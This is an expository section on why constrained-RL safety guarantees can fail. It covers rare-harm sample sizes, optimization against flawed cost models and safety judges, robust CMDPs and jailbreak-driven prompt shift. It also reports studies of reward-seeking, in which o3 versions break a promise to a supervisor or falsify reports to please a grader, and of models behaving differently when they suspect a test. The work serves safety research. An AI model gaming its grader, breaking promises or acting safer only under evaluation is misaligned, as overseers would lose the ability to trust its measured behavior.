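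A limit on the harm in each response does not directly limit the total harm done by a language-model agent, which may write hundreds of responses in one task. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations, and HC-RLHF and RAD likewise assign a cost to one response at a time. If each response independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, a task with 100 responses has a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. To limit harm over the whole task, a developer would have to define the cost and budget for the task, and the agent would generally need to track the harm it had already done.

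## What the guarantees assume: enough samples, the right cost and an unchanged world

A developer who sets a harm budget for a whole task still has to estimate how much harm the agent causes, using a limited number of episodes. The measure of harm may be imperfect, and conditions may change after deployment. Kushwaha and colleagues treat uncertainty about the environment and errors in the objective as problems separate from constrained reinforcement learning. A constraint protects people only if the developer has also dealt with these problems.

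### How many clean episodes a rare harm requires

After n independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a policy's failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. At that rate, a system that runs a million episodes a day could still fail about 100 times a day. If the test contains a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and meeting the same limit takes about 47,000 episodes.

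The bound applies to one policy, chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies for 100 episodes each, and every policy has a 3% chance of failing in each episode. There is a 62% chance that at least one policy completes its test without a failure. The developer can correct for this by allowing each test a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which only doubles the number of episodes needed per policy.

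Tests of average cost can miss rare harm. HC-RLHF, which returns a language model only if it passes a final test, used 4,000 test responses in one experiment. A harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be absent from such a test about 96% of the time. Suppose a model's ordinary responses have an average cost of −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and the rare harmful response has a cost of a million. The true average is about 9, so the model should fail a test with a budget of 0. But when the sample contains no harmful response, the test's upper bound is about −0.96 and the model passes. This would happen about 96% of the time, although the theorem's stated error rate is at most 10% at η = 0.1. With harm this rare, 4,000 responses are far too few for the theorem's normality assumption to hold.

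Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the assumption. But if costs can vary by as much as a million, its margin for 4,000 responses is about 17,000, so the test would reject both this model and every safe one. Reducing the margin to 1 would take more than a trillion responses.

### Estimating rare behavior by extrapolation

Developers can learn more from each test prompt by measuring how close it came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the harmful behavior. A prompt that elicits no harm in one attempt may still do so once in a million attempts. The paper uses the pattern among the highest of these probabilities to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to elicit the behavior.

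Jones and colleagues transform each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the highest transformed values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third of its current size with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one success in 60 attempts.

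Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt probability. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of forecasts underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

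The method assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. It also depends heavily on which ten prompts score highest. If only one unusual kind of prompt causes a certain harm, and the test includes none, the fitted line won't account for that harm. Extrapolation can therefore point to a risk that a clean test would miss, but it can't replace the 30,000 episodes as proof that the risk is low.

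### How optimization exploits errors in the cost

Every bound on constraint violation applies to the measured cost. If a policy keeps its expected measured cost within d, its expected true cost is at most d plus the average amount by which the measured cost understates the true cost. That average is taken over the trained policy's behavior, so a cost model that is accurate on its training data can still be badly wrong on the situations and actions the policy produces.

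Training tends to make the error worse because it favors actions that look safe. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest measured cost will be about 6.9 on average. With a thousand actions, it will be about 3.5.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found this bias in the critics that predict future cost for CPO and a Lagrangian method. In several environments, the predictions were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 episodes. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to similar ones, which greatly reduced constraint violations. However, MICE stores only states that incurred a cost, so it cannot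 help with a harm that the designer left out of the cost function.

Learned measures add their own errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using a reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers rewarded true task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a real robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 24% after training on the learned reward and 10% after training on true completion.

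The usual checks on a reward model would not have revealed the problem. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, mostly because the robot made little progress in the typical failure. Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With a penalty on KL divergence, training makes an outcome more common if its score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Ordinary failures had low scores, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced them. The same should happen with a learned cost. A harm that the cost model scores as safe can become more common by replacing harms that the model scores correctly.

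Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, that one of three layouts in a block-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two. They then repaired the reward by scoring each attempt on images altered to show every object the instruction did not mention in its original place. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures, but it works only for this type of error, which the researchers had already identified.

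### Blind spots in models that judge harm

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, Jev passed 30 (11%) as safe with high confidence. It never confidently flagged a harmless response. Of Jev's errors, a policy trained against it can therefore gain only from those that pass harmful responses as safe.

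The researchers then trained two language models with Jev's probability as the safety reward. In all 11 runs, a separate judge not used in training found fewer harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. These usually fell more slowly than the harmful responses Jev caught, so they made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Before training, a developer could correct for the harm Jev missed. If Jev caught harm in 1% of responses, for example, the true rate would be about 1.1%. Training changed the miss rate, so this correction no longer works afterwards.

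When Lee and colleagues replaced the probability in the reward with a pass or fail, harmful responses were confidently passed more often in both runs. This is probably because a response just below the threshold then gets the same reward as a clearly safe one.

Adding a second judge is of limited help because different judges make similar mistakes. Two other safety classifiers each missed about half of the 30 responses that Jev had missed, whereas each would have missed about three if their errors were independent of Jev's. Human reviewers later found ten harmful responses from training that Jev had confidently passed, and no language model used as a judge caught more than one of them. When Jev had to be more confident to decide alone, its misses fell to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses went to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues recommend that humans audit responses that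 the judge passes with confidence.

An imperfect judge can still make a model much safer. With an added reward for helpfulness, training against Jev reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on the HarmBench test. But it is dangerous to treat the measured rate as the true one, especially after long training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which the gap between learned and true reward grew as optimization became stronger. According to the same paper, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less. In an extreme case in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models earned nearly perfect scores from learned judges of their reasoning while their true accuracy stagnated.

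Cost models can also overstate harm. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model penalizes harmless responses that contain words such as "dangerous" or "lock picking". A language model could lower its measured cost by avoiding those words, without becoming safer.

### Guarantees for a range of environments

Even a perfect measure of cost gives a valid bound only for the environment in which the developer trained or tested. A robust CMDP replaces that single environment with an uncertainty set 𝒫, and requires the policy to satisfy the constraint in every member of the set:

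maximize the lowest J(π) over 𝒫, subject to E[C] ≤ d for every environment in 𝒫

Usually 𝒫 contains all transition probabilities within some distance of those in a simulator. If the real environment's transition probabilities are in 𝒫, the policy's expected cost is within the budget.

A larger set covers more possible changes but reduces the return. Suppose a robot can take a short route that earns 10 or a long route that earns 6. The short route has ten steps, and at each step the robot may slip, at a cost of 1. The long route has no risk of slipping. The cost budget is 0.2, and the simulator's slip probability is 1% per step.

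| Highest slip probability in 𝒫 | Episodes on the short route | Expected return | Expected cost if the true probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 67% | 8.7 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 20% | 6.8 | 0.2 |

If the true probability is 10%, only the most cautious policy meets the budget. But that policy gives up about a third of the return, which is unnecessary if the simulator was accurate.

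Experiments show the same tradeoff. In a gambling task in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), the agent planned for a 60% chance of winning each bet. A larger uncertainty set helped when the true chance was 60% or less, but could reduce performance when the true chance was higher. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated one-legged robot trained with a narrow set performed poorly under strong noise, and a set 20 to 50 times as wide restored its performance. In both cases, the best size depended on how much the world would change, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

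Robust constraints are also harder to enforce. The environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost, and the duality gap can be positive, so multiplier methods may fail. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) introduced the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, and it does so in O(1/ε⁴) iterations.

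*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to order 1/(ξ²ε²) with zero violation. Its algorithm reduces cost when the worst-case violation is large and otherwise improves the main objective. It requires a known margin ξ by which the optimal policy stays below every budget, whereas zero-violation methods for ordinary CMDPs require a known safe policy. Requiring this margin is demanding because an optimal policy usually uses its whole budget. If the margin is unknown, the algorithm takes order 1/ε⁴ iterations and is guaranteed only to keep violations to at most ε. Both algorithms must also repeatedly find the worst environment for the current policy. This is NP-hard in general, so developers usually let the probabilities in each state vary independently. The set then includes environments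 where the worst case occurs in every state at once.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* takes a similar approach. Its bounds on lost return and on constraint violation both include a term proportional to the width of the set, so a large set also weakens the guarantee, and more training does not remove this term. The paper notes that its first version omitted the term, an error found in public review. In a test, the researchers trained agents on a grid without slipping and then made it slippery. The robust agent had learned a longer, safer path, while the ordinary one took the shortest path past the hazards.

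A developer who keeps collecting data can let the caution shrink over time. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) maintain a probability distribution over possible environments and apply CVaR to it, so the agent plans for the worst share of the environments that still seem plausible. They prove that the agent's pessimism about a policy's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. This pessimism accounts only for uncertainty about a fixed environment. If the environment changes after the agent has collected most of its data, the agent's model will be wrong and it will have little caution left to compensate.

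For a language model, the environment includes the people who write to it. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of jailbreak prompts. If 1% of test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall rate of harm is about 0.3%. If the share of jailbreaks rises to 30% after release, the rate rises to about 6%, although the model has not changed. A CVaR limit at α = 0.1 would not cover this change either, because it only covers shifts that make prompts up to ten times as likely, and jailbreaks have become thirty times as likely.

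### Avoiding harm and avoiding registered cost

A bound on cost restricts what a policy does under certain conditions, but it doesn't identify what the policy has learned. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost whenever a ceiling camera records a collision. One policy has learned to avoid all collisions, and another only those in view of a camera. During training, cameras cover every aisle, so the two policies act identically and satisfy the same bound. If the warehouse then opens an aisle without cameras, the second policy may drive recklessly there. Collisions would rise, but the recorded cost would stay within the budget and the bound would still hold.

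Training cannot distinguish these policies as long as they produce the same behavior, but researchers can by changing what a model believes about how it is scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behavior and that the developer's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies do what they believe the grader rewards, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

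They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
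| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been tested only when it believed the grader rewards honesty, it would have seemed more honest than the early one. A second task, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests of coding style, the model's tendency to follow the grader also grew during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed much less.

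To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it had trouble with a model trained to please users. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the increase during training was weaker or uncertain on some of those tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how released models behave. The experiments concerned reward rather than a separate safety cost, but a cost model is also a grader, and a language model could learn to follow its judgments in the same way.

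More training data may not solve the problem. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets as much reward as a model that follows the developer's intentions, so training does not favor the second.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even 30,000 clean episodes show only how it behaves in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in 2025 Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested in the models' written thoughts. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

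The size of the effect is in dispute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that a reasoning model's statements about being tested had little effect on its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that suspicion could also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, because the model may infer that its actions have no real consequences. A test result could therefore be wrong in either direction, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

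More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated real use of GPT-5.2 and measured signs of test awareness in three ways. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests. But similar rates of awareness do not guarantee similar behavior, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

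A limit on behavior is useful whatever the motive behind it. Passengers benefit from a low crash rate whether a car's policy avoids crashes or only recorded crashes, as long as the records are complete and the roads are like those in the test. The motive matters when a developer wants to predict behavior outside those conditions. Developers can rely less on such predictions if human reviewers keep checking random samples of real use.

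These checks find a change only after it has begun to cause harm. Suppose a system runs a million episodes a day, reviewers check 1,000 of them, and a change in the environment raises the rate of harm from zero to 1 in 1,000. About 1,000 episodes would be harmful on the first day, and the reviewers would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them.
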